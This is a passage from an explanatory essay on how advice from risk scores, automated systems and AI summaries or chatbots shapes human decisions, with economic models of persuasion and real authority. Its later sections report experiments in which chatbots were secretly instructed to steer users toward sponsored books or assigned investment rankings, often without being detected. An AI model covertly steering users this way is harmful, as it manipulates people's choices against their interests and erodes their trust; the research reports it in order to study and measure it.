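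Judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, which let the economist Alex Albright estimate the recommendations' separate effect. A lenient recommendation made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the state's recommendation can share the blame if they release someone who goes on to commit a violent crime. The public can see that mistake, but not the mistake of jailing someone who could have been released safely, because a defendant in jail has no chance to show it.

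Judges did not always follow the recommendation. In an earlier paper on the same reform, Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found that judges gradually moved back towards their earlier practices after the reform.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give a formal model of how a recommendation can change the perceived cost of a mistake. Let J be the cost of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and R the cost of releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear. A judge who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible should release anyone whose risk is no higher than

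t = J / (J + R)

If releasing the wrong person is three times as bad as jailing the wrong person, t is 25 per cent. McLaughlin and Spiess then suppose that a mistake costs the judge more if it went against the recommendation. The extra cost could come from an audit, bad publicity or simply the judge's own regret. Call it X for releasing someone against a recommendation of jail, and Y for jailing someone against a recommendation of release. The highest risk at which the judge will release a defendant becomes

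t = J / (J + R + X) if the recommendation is jail

t = (J + Y) / (J + R + Y) if the recommendation is release

If J is 1, R is 3, and X and Y are both 1, the limit is 20 per cent after a recommendation of jail and 40 per cent after a recommendation of release. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 30 per cent will jail the defendant in the first case and release them in the second. The 30 per cent already reflects anything the judge learned from the recommendation, so the outcome changes because of the judge's exposure to blame.

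McLaughlin and Spiess use a simple example to show how this harms everyone else. The judge and the machine each have a private piece of evidence, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. The defendant will offend if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The machine recommends jail when its number is above 0.5. With the same losses as before, the average loss to society per case is as follows.

| Situation | Average cost |
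|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.375 |
| Judge with a recommendation and no extra fear of blame | 0.188 |
| Judge who never dares to contradict "jail" | 0.219 |
| Judge who never dares to contradict either recommendation | 0.500 |

An honest recommendation halves the loss if the judge treats it purely as information. A judge who is afraid to contradict it in either direction does worse than one with no help, because the judge's own evidence no longer affects the decision. The designer could then bring the loss back down to 0.375 at best by moving the cut-off.

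In this example, the best cut-off depends on whether the machine decides or advises. If it decided alone, it should jail anyone whose risk it put above 25 per cent. If it advises a judge who has no fear of blame, it does better to recommend jail only above 50 per cent. Advising at 25 per cent would raise the average loss from 0.188 to 0.234, because the judge would learn less from the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if judges are especially afraid to contradict one of the recommendations, the machine should usually give that recommendation less often. They also suggest withholding advice in borderline cases, so that judges use their own evidence where it matters most.

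The model does not specify how large X and Y are in real courts. Y may well be small, since needless jailing is hard to detect. If so, recommendations of jail would constrain judges more than recommendations of release would. But Albright's finding suggests that a lenient recommendation can also have an effect the model omits, which is to make a wrong release less damaging to the judge. If this reduced R from 3 to 2, the limit would rise from 25 to 33 per cent.

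### Officials who overrule the score

Scores can influence officials' decisions, but officials do not always follow them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline whose software sometimes showed staff the wrong risk score because of a technical fault. It found that staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. A later paper on the same fault, Chouldechova (2022), reported that decisions overall moved closer to the software's assessments after the hotline introduced the software.

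This is some of the best evidence for leaving the decision with a person, because it comes from professionals handling real cases. The staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice a score that made no sense. Their success is weaker evidence about cases where the score is accurate but the cut-off is badly chosen, because a family's records can't show that the cut-off is wrong.

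In a randomised trial, a bail score also had little overall effect on a judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed the trial's early data in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). For some defendants, chosen at random, the judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation. One possible reason for the small effect is that such scores rely largely on age and criminal record, which a judge can usually find in the file.

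The average effect of a risk assessment can understate its influence on judges, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Green and Chen describe an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced an imaginary defendant. A risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of staff in Douglas County discussing 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect, some of which had been randomly assigned to teams with access to the scoring software. High scores changed only two decisions. Nobody questioned a score that matched what the team already thought, but when a score didn't match, the team usually looked for a fault in the software, such as too much emphasis on a family's history, and kept to its decision.

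The order of events may explain much of this. The county told staff to discuss each case and reach a view before they looked at the score, so they would have had to change their minds to follow a score that conflicted with that view. The score might have had more influence if staff had seen it first. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant relationship between scores and decisions, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. At the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval, the odds of an investigation would be about three times as high for a score of 20 as for a score of 1.

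Fear of blame came up in these meetings too. One team that had decided to take no action worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score". In the larger trial that the transcripts came from, staff with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no less likely to investigate low-risk ones. One would expect this if a high score made staff afraid of missing a case and a low score did little to reassure them.

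### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Colorado teams averaged twelve minutes on each report. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, soldiers operating the American Patriot air-defence system sometimes had about one minute to decide. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

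In each case, the software mislabelled the aircraft. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army research report, attributes the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents to this kind of misclassification. The report also credits the Patriot with successful defences against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which it carried out automatically while soldiers monitored it.

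The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes besides the label. The aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery was operating alone, without the communications links that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The crew's training had focused on general threats rather than on the threats they were likely to meet in Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence.

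The label mattered because the rules allowed the battery's crew to destroy an "anti-radiation missile" heading for them, which would have threatened their lives. Like the pilots who believed a display that put the ice in the wrong place, they could reason correctly from the label to the wrong action. But the label alone did not make them fire so soon. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The Tornado's crew might have survived the wrong label if the battery had held fire for a few more minutes.

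The label also depended on a cut-off. The board found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because the designers had based them on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq might have. Broad criteria, like any lenient threshold, produce more false alarms, and many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq and Kuwait. In an invented example, the criteria match 99 per cent of real missiles and one friendly flight in 10,000. If the enemy fires one anti-radiation missile during a campaign with 40,000 friendly flights, about five objects will receive the label, four of them friendly.

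The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile, with no indication of how often such symbols were wrong. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That training made sense for a heavy missile attack, when a crew that stopped to question each label might be killed before it finished. In 2003 Iraq fired few missiles and allied aircraft flew thousands of missions, but crews used the same software and were still in the habit of trusting it.

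## How AI summaries and chat answers select and word the evidence

The Patriot crew saw a single symbol for each aircraft, while someone who asks a chatbot about a case gets whole paragraphs. Those paragraphs may leave less room for judgment than they seem to, because the language model that writes them, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, also selects and arranges the evidence. It draws on only some documents, leaves out most of what they contain, puts one fact first, gives some points more space and sounds more or less confident. In a conversation it may also suggest what to ask next, which affects what the person goes on to learn.

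An AI summary filters evidence by leaving facts out, ranks it by putting some facts first, and frames it through its choice of words. People can sometimes undo filtering or ranking when each occurs separately, for example by scrolling down a list of hotels. A summary combines all three in a few fluent sentences, which makes them hard for readers to separate. Researchers also have trouble separating them, because although Expedia could shuffle its hotels and change nothing else, moving a fact to the start of a paragraph usually means rewording the rest.

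### Two accurate summaries of one patient

In an invented example, an emergency department doctor must decide whether to give a 74-year-old woman more fluid through a drip. Her record contains eight relevant facts.

| Fact in the record | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| She has heart failure | – | Yes |
| Her doctors suspect sepsis from pneumonia | Yes | Yes |
| Her blood pressure on arrival was 96/58 | Yes | – |
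| After a litre of fluid it was 106/62 | Yes | Yes |
| Her usual blood pressure is 108/65 | – | Yes |
| Her lactate is raised, a sign that her tissues may lack oxygen | Yes | – |
| She has passed little urine | Yes | – |
| She has needed extra oxygen since the fluid | – | Yes |

Summary A reads: "Suspected sepsis from pneumonia. Blood pressure was 96/58 on arrival and rose to 106/62 after a litre of fluid. Lactate is raised, and she has passed little urine."

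Summary B reads: "Heart failure, with suspected sepsis from pneumonia. She has needed extra oxygen since receiving a litre of fluid. Blood pressure is 106/62, close to her usual 108/65."

A doctor who reads only the first will probably give more fluid, because it seems to be working and the patient seems to need it. One who reads only the second will probably stop, because the patient's blood pressure is back to normal and the fluid may be collecting in her lungs. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) notes that excess fluid can build up in the lungs of patients with sepsis, and that heart failure can limit how much fluid doctors are able to give.

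Neither summary contains a false statement or a recommendation. Each uses five of the eight facts. There are 56 ways to choose five facts from eight and 120 ways to order them, so even without changing the wording there are 6,720 possible summaries, all of which could pass a check for false statements.

A stricter test is whether a summary includes every fact that could change the decision. Both summaries fail this test because A omits the heart failure and B omits the raised lactate. But only someone who knows what is being decided can apply it. If the doctor were choosing an antibiotic, a penicillin allergy would matter more than the patient's usual blood pressure.

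*AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy* (Goodman, Yi and Morgan, in the medical journal *JAMA*, 2024) argues that summaries without errors can still differ in what they include and emphasise, and that those differences can influence a clinician's decision.

Recent models can answer accurately and still leave out information. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers about cancer research papers with experts' answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers and invented or distorted nothing, but 67 of GPT-5's answers and 68 of Gemini's left out something the experts had included. Some of the omissions may have been trivial, and both models often added correct points the experts had not made. But the models tended to omit the same information, so asking a second model would often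 fail to recover it.

### Changes in tone

Some researchers regard summarising as a solved problem, because people often prefer models' summaries to human ones and find fewer invented statements in them. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes this. Human writers often add background on purpose, so a test that counts any added material as invention will make the models look better than they are. Neither people's preferences nor a count of invented statements would show a problem with summary A or summary B.

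Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often AI summaries changed the tone of the original text. They had six models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26 per cent of cases.

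The first version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, put the figure at 22 per cent for four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Phi-3 mini and two small Llama models. They averaged 20 per cent for reviews and 24 per cent for interviews. The overall figure rose because Alessa and colleagues added two newer models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, which averaged 27 per cent for reviews and 44 per cent for interviews. All six models are small or old compared with the assistants most people use in late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current products change the tone of a text.

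Some of the apparent changes are probably labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed with customers' star ratings 92 per cent of the time. If it mislabelled 8 per cent of the originals and, independently, 8 per cent of the summaries, about 15 per cent of pairs would falsely seem to change tone. The actual share of false changes is probably lower, because an ambiguous review is likely to produce an equally ambiguous summary. Even so, labelling errors could account for much of the 14.5 to 16 per cent that three of the older models scored on reviews, though they are much less likely to explain a score of 44 per cent.

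A summary can also change a review's tone without distorting it. In one example, a customer praises a tablet's apps, light weight and speed, complains about its storage and battery, and ends by saying they are returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. The summary gives less space to the praise, but a shopper who concluded from it that the customer disliked the tablet would be right.

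One of the paper's reviewers objected that it did not compare the models with human summarisers, who also choose what to emphasise. Alessa and colleagues replied that people could never summarise so much text, so the relevant test is whether the models' changes are acceptable. That is reasonable for Amazon reviews, but a hospital choosing between software and a junior doctor would want the comparison. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) made such a comparison for news in *Frame In, Frame Out*. They examined 27 summarisation models and found that the models' summaries often framed events more than human summaries did, particularly on science and public health.

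Asking for neutrality did little. When the researchers told Llama 3 8B to be unbiased and keep the tone of the original, its rate of changes rose from 14.5 to 15.2 per cent for reviews and fell from 21.9 to 21.0 per cent for interviews. Other remedies reduced one problem while worsening another. Making the model use fewer negative words cut changes of tone in reviews by about one percentage point, but the share of summaries that leaned towards the beginning of the review rose from 7 to 18 per cent.

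### Broader claims than the research made

A summary can also keep the tone of a study and claim more than the study did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

- It made a general statement without saying how many people it applied to, such as "parental warmth is protective".
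- It reported a past result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

One abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This much broader claim omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the lack of any effect on body mass index.

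Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every model they tested this way except Claude, and they do not know why. Setting the models to produce less random text reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent.

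The paper reports no significant difference between the original abstracts and the summaries written by any Claude model, and recommends Claude for summarising science. This seems too favourable to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Forty of its summaries had broad conclusions, compared with 20 of the abstracts. It broadened 22 conclusions and narrowed only two, which would very rarely happen by chance.

Experts overgeneralise too, but less often. Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 medical articles and compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that specialists had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

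The count treats all broadening alike, although changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader claims were true. For anyone who wants AI only to analyse information, the most serious change is from a description to a recommendation. One abstract said its results supported a Mediterranean diet after heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary said the diet "should be considered". But such changes were rare in the four older models. Given a simple request, they turned a description into advice in 19 of 800 summaries, and advice into a description in 30.

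Some evidence suggests that newer models have the same tendency. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated broad scientific statements more highly than experts or the public did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting science, while people clearly disliked them. However, rating a sentence is different from writing a summary, so this doesn't show how often ChatGPT-5 overgeneralises when summarising.

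### What ordinary assistants do to decisions

To test whether distortions in summaries affect decisions, Alessa's team recruited 70 people to read either product reviews or models' summaries of them. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases after reading a summary, and in 52 per cent after reading the original. The university calls this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a 62 per cent increase. People were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more after reading a summary.

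Nobody had instructed the models to sell anything, but the researchers deliberately chose summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Only about 4 per cent of the four older models' review summaries did this. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points, the average effect across all reviews would be about 1.3 points. Changes away from a positive tone were more common, at around 7 per cent for three of the models and 23 per cent for the fourth. These presumably put buyers off, so the summaries might have slightly reduced sales overall. The experiment shows that a change of tone can have a large effect on purchases, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a typical summary.

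Even a summary of someone's own notes can affect how they go about a decision. In *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, Quan and Chin (2026) ran two experiments with 54 people each. Participants chose between two options by uncovering facts about them one at a time, and could stop whenever they liked. Some had an assistant, built on GPT-4o-mini and instructed to be neutral and concise, that summarised their notes. One version gave the gist, while another kept the details. Each summary came with a question about the person's priorities or what they still needed to know.

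People with the assistant made more accurate choices and were more confident than those without it, especially when the value of further searching was hard to predict. Detailed summaries encouraged people to explore more. Those who saw the gist combined the evidence more efficiently and seemed less inclined to search longer than necessary, though the second effect was only a tendency in the data.

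Stopping sooner could be an advantage in this task, but in the emergency department, a doctor who feels well informed after reading summary A might stop before reaching the line about heart failure. The experiment also gave the model little chance to hide anything, because participants had chosen and written the notes themselves. An assistant that reads the whole record and writes the only version the doctor sees has far more influence over what the doctor knows.

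Studies of doctors suggest that information influences them in ways that counting accepted and rejected advice doesn't capture. Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they treated difficult sepsis cases. The physicians saw eight kinds of AI-generated information, which the paper calls "reasoning cues", using "cue" more broadly than for a mark on an image. These included unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done with similar patients, and recommended plans. Depending on the kind, they could help a physician resolve a contradiction, consider an alternative or settle on a preferred plan.

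Telling a tired physician that most other doctors gave fluid comes close to recommending it, even though the statement only describes what they did. Listening to people think aloud is a good way to discover influences like this, but it is less useful for estimating how often such influences change a treatment or whether the change helps the patient.

### Assistants with instructions to persuade

The largest effects come from experiments in which researchers instructed assistants to steer people. These experiments show what a model can do for an owner who wants a particular outcome, but not how often an ordinary assistant steers people.

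In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had British participants spend ten minutes talking to a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two novels by Haruki Murakami. The assistant had secret instructions to favour one novel by highlighting its strengths and playing down its weaknesses, but not to lie. About 36 per cent of the 528 people in the analysis would have chosen the other book if the instructions had favoured it.

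An assistant with instructions to favour the realistic novel *Norwegian Wood* spoke to a reader who liked fantasy and crime. It acknowledged that *Kafka on the Shore*, with its talking cats and fish falling from the sky, might suit them better, but then presented *Norwegian Wood* as a chance to try something new. When another reader said they liked thrillers, an assistant recommended *Kafka on the Shore* for its suspense. A model with enough true facts about two good books can find a reason for almost anyone to choose either.

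The 36 per cent figure compares two assistants that steered people in opposite directions. Compared with a neutral assistant, their average effect would be about half that, assuming the neutral assistant's results fell between theirs. The choice was also hypothetical, and few people feel strongly about which of two unfamiliar novels by the same author to read.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a larger and more realistic test in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Their 2,012 participants, all regular readers of e-books, each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books shown to each person to be sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and the rest talked to a chatbot based on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B.

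| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

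The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly. The neutral chatbot described sponsored and other books in much the same way, which is mildly reassuring about ordinary assistants. But it used the books' original descriptions, and sponsorship was assigned at random, so there was nothing about the sponsored books to make it favour them. The result therefore doesn't rule out other kinds of bias, such as one towards famous authors.

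The persuasive chatbots worked partly by neglecting the alternatives. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. They described the other books flatly and were much more likely to add caveats to them. People chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the chatbots used these tactics more, but the tactics may not have caused the difference because the models chose their own tactics. The chatbots often embellished but rarely invented things outright. A salesperson could have defended most of their sentences, just as a doctor could defend each sentence of summary A.

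People who had chosen a book under persuasion were no more likely than others to give it up for a dollar. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. The result may also mean that the steering did readers little harm, because the sponsored books were chosen at random from those that matched their requests. A sponsor with an inferior product might do more harm, or might find people harder to persuade.

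### The same advice with personal details

The persuasive chatbots could change which books they discussed as well as how they described them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of wording alone. In the study, 240 American investors ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4 and then ranked the companies again. The model argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance without regard to merit, and presented it as its own judgment. This was decision selection, since the assistant openly recommended an order.

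For half the participants, the model connected its arguments to their age, work, income, household and values. Both groups received the same company data, and the model followed the same sequence of arguments. When the model used these personal details, 59.2 per cent of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent when it did not. People in the personalised group also moved further towards the model's ranking. Matching the model's conversational style to each person's personality had no reliable effect.

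The model's ranking here had nothing to do with the client, and the personal details only made an arbitrary recommendation seem relevant. A financial adviser should consider a client's circumstances, and someone close to retirement has good reason to avoid a risky company. But a firm could just as easily use such details to make the investment that pays it the highest commission seem right for the client.

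### Noticing the influence

In the book-buying experiment, only 22 per cent of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 15 per cent did when it was told to conceal its aim. Those who noticed bias usually named the right books. Chatbots that concealed their aim persuaded fewer people, but still far more than the neutral one did.

Werner's participants were more alert, and 61 per cent detected the steering. They had read beforehand that the assistant served a seller who preferred some books to others. They also had only two books to compare and could earn money for answering correctly. Yet the assistant significantly influenced even the people who detected the steering.

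Warnings and labels also had limited success. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, they roughly doubled the detection score, but more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book. That share fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a 1-point increase to a 12-point reduction, so labels may help somewhat. Even when a label shows that a book's promotion was paid for, readers can't see what the chatbot left out about the other books.

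Investors who heard arguments based on their own lives felt more influenced (5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the others). But their ratings of the model's correctness, intelligence and trustworthiness did not detectably change. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys to detect whether its assistant was steering customers would probably have missed the effect.

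## How far an adviser without a vote can steer

The shopping assistants in these experiments changed which books people chose, though the assistants could not make the choice for them. Human advisers had this kind of influence long before chatbots did, and economists and organisation theorists have worked out where it comes from and how large it can get.

### Conclusions without the evidence

A bank's loan committee rarely reads a borrower's invoices. An analyst reads them and reports that the borrower's finances are sound, and the committee starts from that conclusion. March and Simon, in *Organizations* (1958; second edition 1993), called this **uncertainty absorption**, in which someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on only the inference. The committee can't easily check the inference, so it has to judge the analyst instead, and the analyst gains influence over loans without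 voting on them.

Doubts can disappear each time a finding is passed on. Suppose an intelligence analyst is 80 per cent sure that a photograph shows a missile site, and reports "a missile site". A second analyst takes this as fact, is 80 per cent sure that such a site would be active, and reports "an active missile site". The minister's briefing then has a 64 per cent chance of being correct, but it mentions neither analyst's doubts. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that decision-makers have to guess how strong the evidence is unless experts tell them.

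*Uncertainty, Social Location and Influence in Decision Making* compared the influence of formal status with that of informal roles in administrative and technical decisions. People who brought information in from outside had more influence when the task and its environment were more uncertain.

Information analysis, the second stage of automation, is uncertainty absorption by a machine, which passes on its inferences instead of the evidence behind them. An organisation cannot avoid this entirely, because nobody has time to read everything, and a good analyst's inferences may be better than the committee's own. But it means that a committee can have the right to decide and still have very little control over what happens.

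### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997) turned this observation into a mathematical model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They call effective authority "real authority".

In the model, a manager and a subordinate face several projects that look alike until someone investigates. At least one would be very bad, so neither wants to choose blindly. The manager finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A manager who knows the facts picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate knows them, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because his choice is usually good for her too and her own guess might be a disaster. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

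(1 − E) × e

Suppose a manager has time to investigate 20 per cent of decisions and her subordinate knows the facts 90 per cent of the time. The subordinate effectively makes 72 of every 100 decisions, the manager makes 20, and in the other eight neither knows enough to act. If the two would prefer the same project 70 per cent of the time, the manager would have chosen differently in about 22 of the subordinate's 72 decisions had she known what he knew.

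She is still right to approve them. If her favourite project is worth B to her, and his is worth nothing to her when it differs from hers, approving his proposals gives her an average of 0.70B per decision, before deducting anything for her time. Refusing everything she had not investigated would give her 0.20B. Rubber-stamping can therefore be a sensible response to a lack of information.

The model also predicts that people will check a better adviser less. If α is the chance that the manager and subordinate prefer the same project, and e is the chance that the subordinate knows the facts, the manager's benefit from investigating a decision is (1 − αe)B. With α at 70 per cent, this falls from 0.65B to 0.30B as e rises from 50 to 100 per cent. Someone who stops checking an accurate machine may be making the same calculation, and will then miss more cases in which its output serves somebody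 else's interests.

Overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates even when the rules stay the same, and so does the order of events. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only once the document is finished, and usually have to approve it because they have no time left to investigate. The child-welfare teams in Colorado, by contrast, reached a view before looking at the score.

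Managers may accept this loss of control because subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into investigating. That reason is weaker for software, because overruling it does not make its analysis less thorough, though its makers might put in less effort.

A manager who keeps the right to decide can also hear less from her subordinates. A subordinate whose interests differ enough from hers does better by withholding facts that would help her investigate, since she might use what she learns to overrule him. If he had the right to decide, he would lose nothing by sharing those facts.

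Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that formal authority always stays at the top, because a boss can overturn any subordinate's decision. If so, a person's power to overrule a machine is little evidence of who controls the outcome, since the head of a large organisation could overrule almost anybody in it.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has influence because he knows more than the manager. An adviser can also have influence by choosing what information is produced. Alonso and Câmara note in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* that people can sway a decision-maker by deciding what a public experiment can reveal.

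*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, regardless of guilt. He chooses which tests to run and which questions to ask, but must by law report the full results.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. A complete investigation would convict the guilty 30 per cent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always flags the guilty and also flags innocent people with probability 3/7. When the judge sees a flag, Bayes' rule for updating beliefs gives

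P(guilty | flag) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough for a conviction. For every 100 defendants, the results are as follows.

| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Total convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Complete | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

The prosecutor raises convictions from 0 to 60 per cent without reporting anything false. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and why he designed it that way. She is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as with no investigation, because out of every 100 defendants she now correctly convicts 30 guilty people but also wrongly convicts 30 innocent ones.

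The trick is to avoid proving more than the judge requires. A complete investigation would make her certain about the guilty, but she needs only 50 per cent, so the prosecutor can mix in one innocent person for each guilty one. If p is the share of defendants who are guilty and t is the probability of guilt the judge requires, the most convictions he can get is

p / t

as long as t is greater than p. A judge who thinks that convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one will require 90 per cent. The prosecutor can then get only 33 convictions, about three of them wrongful. By her own standards this judge still gains nothing from the investigation, since those three or so wrongful convictions do as much harm as acquitting all 30 guilty defendants would have done.

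The judge's right to decide limits the prosecutor, who would convict all 100 defendants if the choice were his. Bayes' rule also limits him, because her average belief that a defendant is guilty has to stay at 30 per cent. Here it does, with 40 defendants at zero and 60 at 50 per cent. He exploits the threshold at which her decision switches from acquittal to conviction. If she instead set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same whatever investigation he chose.

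Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that anything an adviser can gain from a complicated report, the adviser can gain by recommending an action that the decision-maker then always follows. An adviser can also get the same result without making recommendations. The prosecutor could label his two results "match" and "no match" instead of "convict" and "acquit" without losing any convictions. A ban on recommendations would therefore not change a perfectly rational judge's decisions. The Kentucky bail reform suggests that real people respond to the recommendation itself, not only to the information it conveys, so a ban might still help them.

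### What the result depends on

The 60 per cent figure depends on the assumptions that the prosecutor commits to a procedure the judge knows, that the judge reasons correctly about it, and that nobody else supplies evidence.

Commitment is more common than it sounds. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite schools that choose a coarse grading scale, agencies that choose how to score hospitals, and researchers who must register a drug trial before enrolling anyone. Software fits the assumption well because the same code runs on every case. A vendor who sets a sepsis alarm to go off early is in much the same position as the prosecutor, but only if the hospital knows the setting. Hospitals often don't know it, and vendors can change the code.

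The prosecutor also has to know the judge well. If she requires 51 per cent, an investigation designed for 50 per cent produces no convictions. Robertson makes this point about a judge who feels losses more strongly than gains. The prosecutor can still benefit, but persuasion fails if he underestimates how strongly she feels them. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know how many defendants are guilty. Such a prosecutor could leave a margin for error by flagging only a third of the innocent, which would still yield 53 convictions and would satisfy any judge who required 56 per cent or less. Software that records thousands of one person's decisions could estimate that person's threshold and would need less margin.

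A prosecutor can cheat a little without losing convictions, even when the judge expects it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies reports that are honest only some of the time, such as those of a central bank under pressure from a country's leader. Suppose the judge knows that the prosecutor replaces the true result with a flag in 20 per cent of cases. The prosecutor can compensate by designing the real investigation to flag only two-sevenths of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, the 80 honest reports then flag 24 guilty and 16 innocent people, and the 20 false ones flag six guilty and 14 innocent. Half of the 60 flags are correct, and the judge convicts all 60 people. But if the prosecutor cheats in more than three-sevenths of cases, most of the people flagged will be innocent however he designs the investigation, and the judge will ignore every flag.

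### Advisers who can say anything

At the extreme, the adviser commits to nothing and can send any message without penalty, which economists call **cheap talk**. The prosecutor would call every defendant guilty, so the judge would learn nothing and convict no one.

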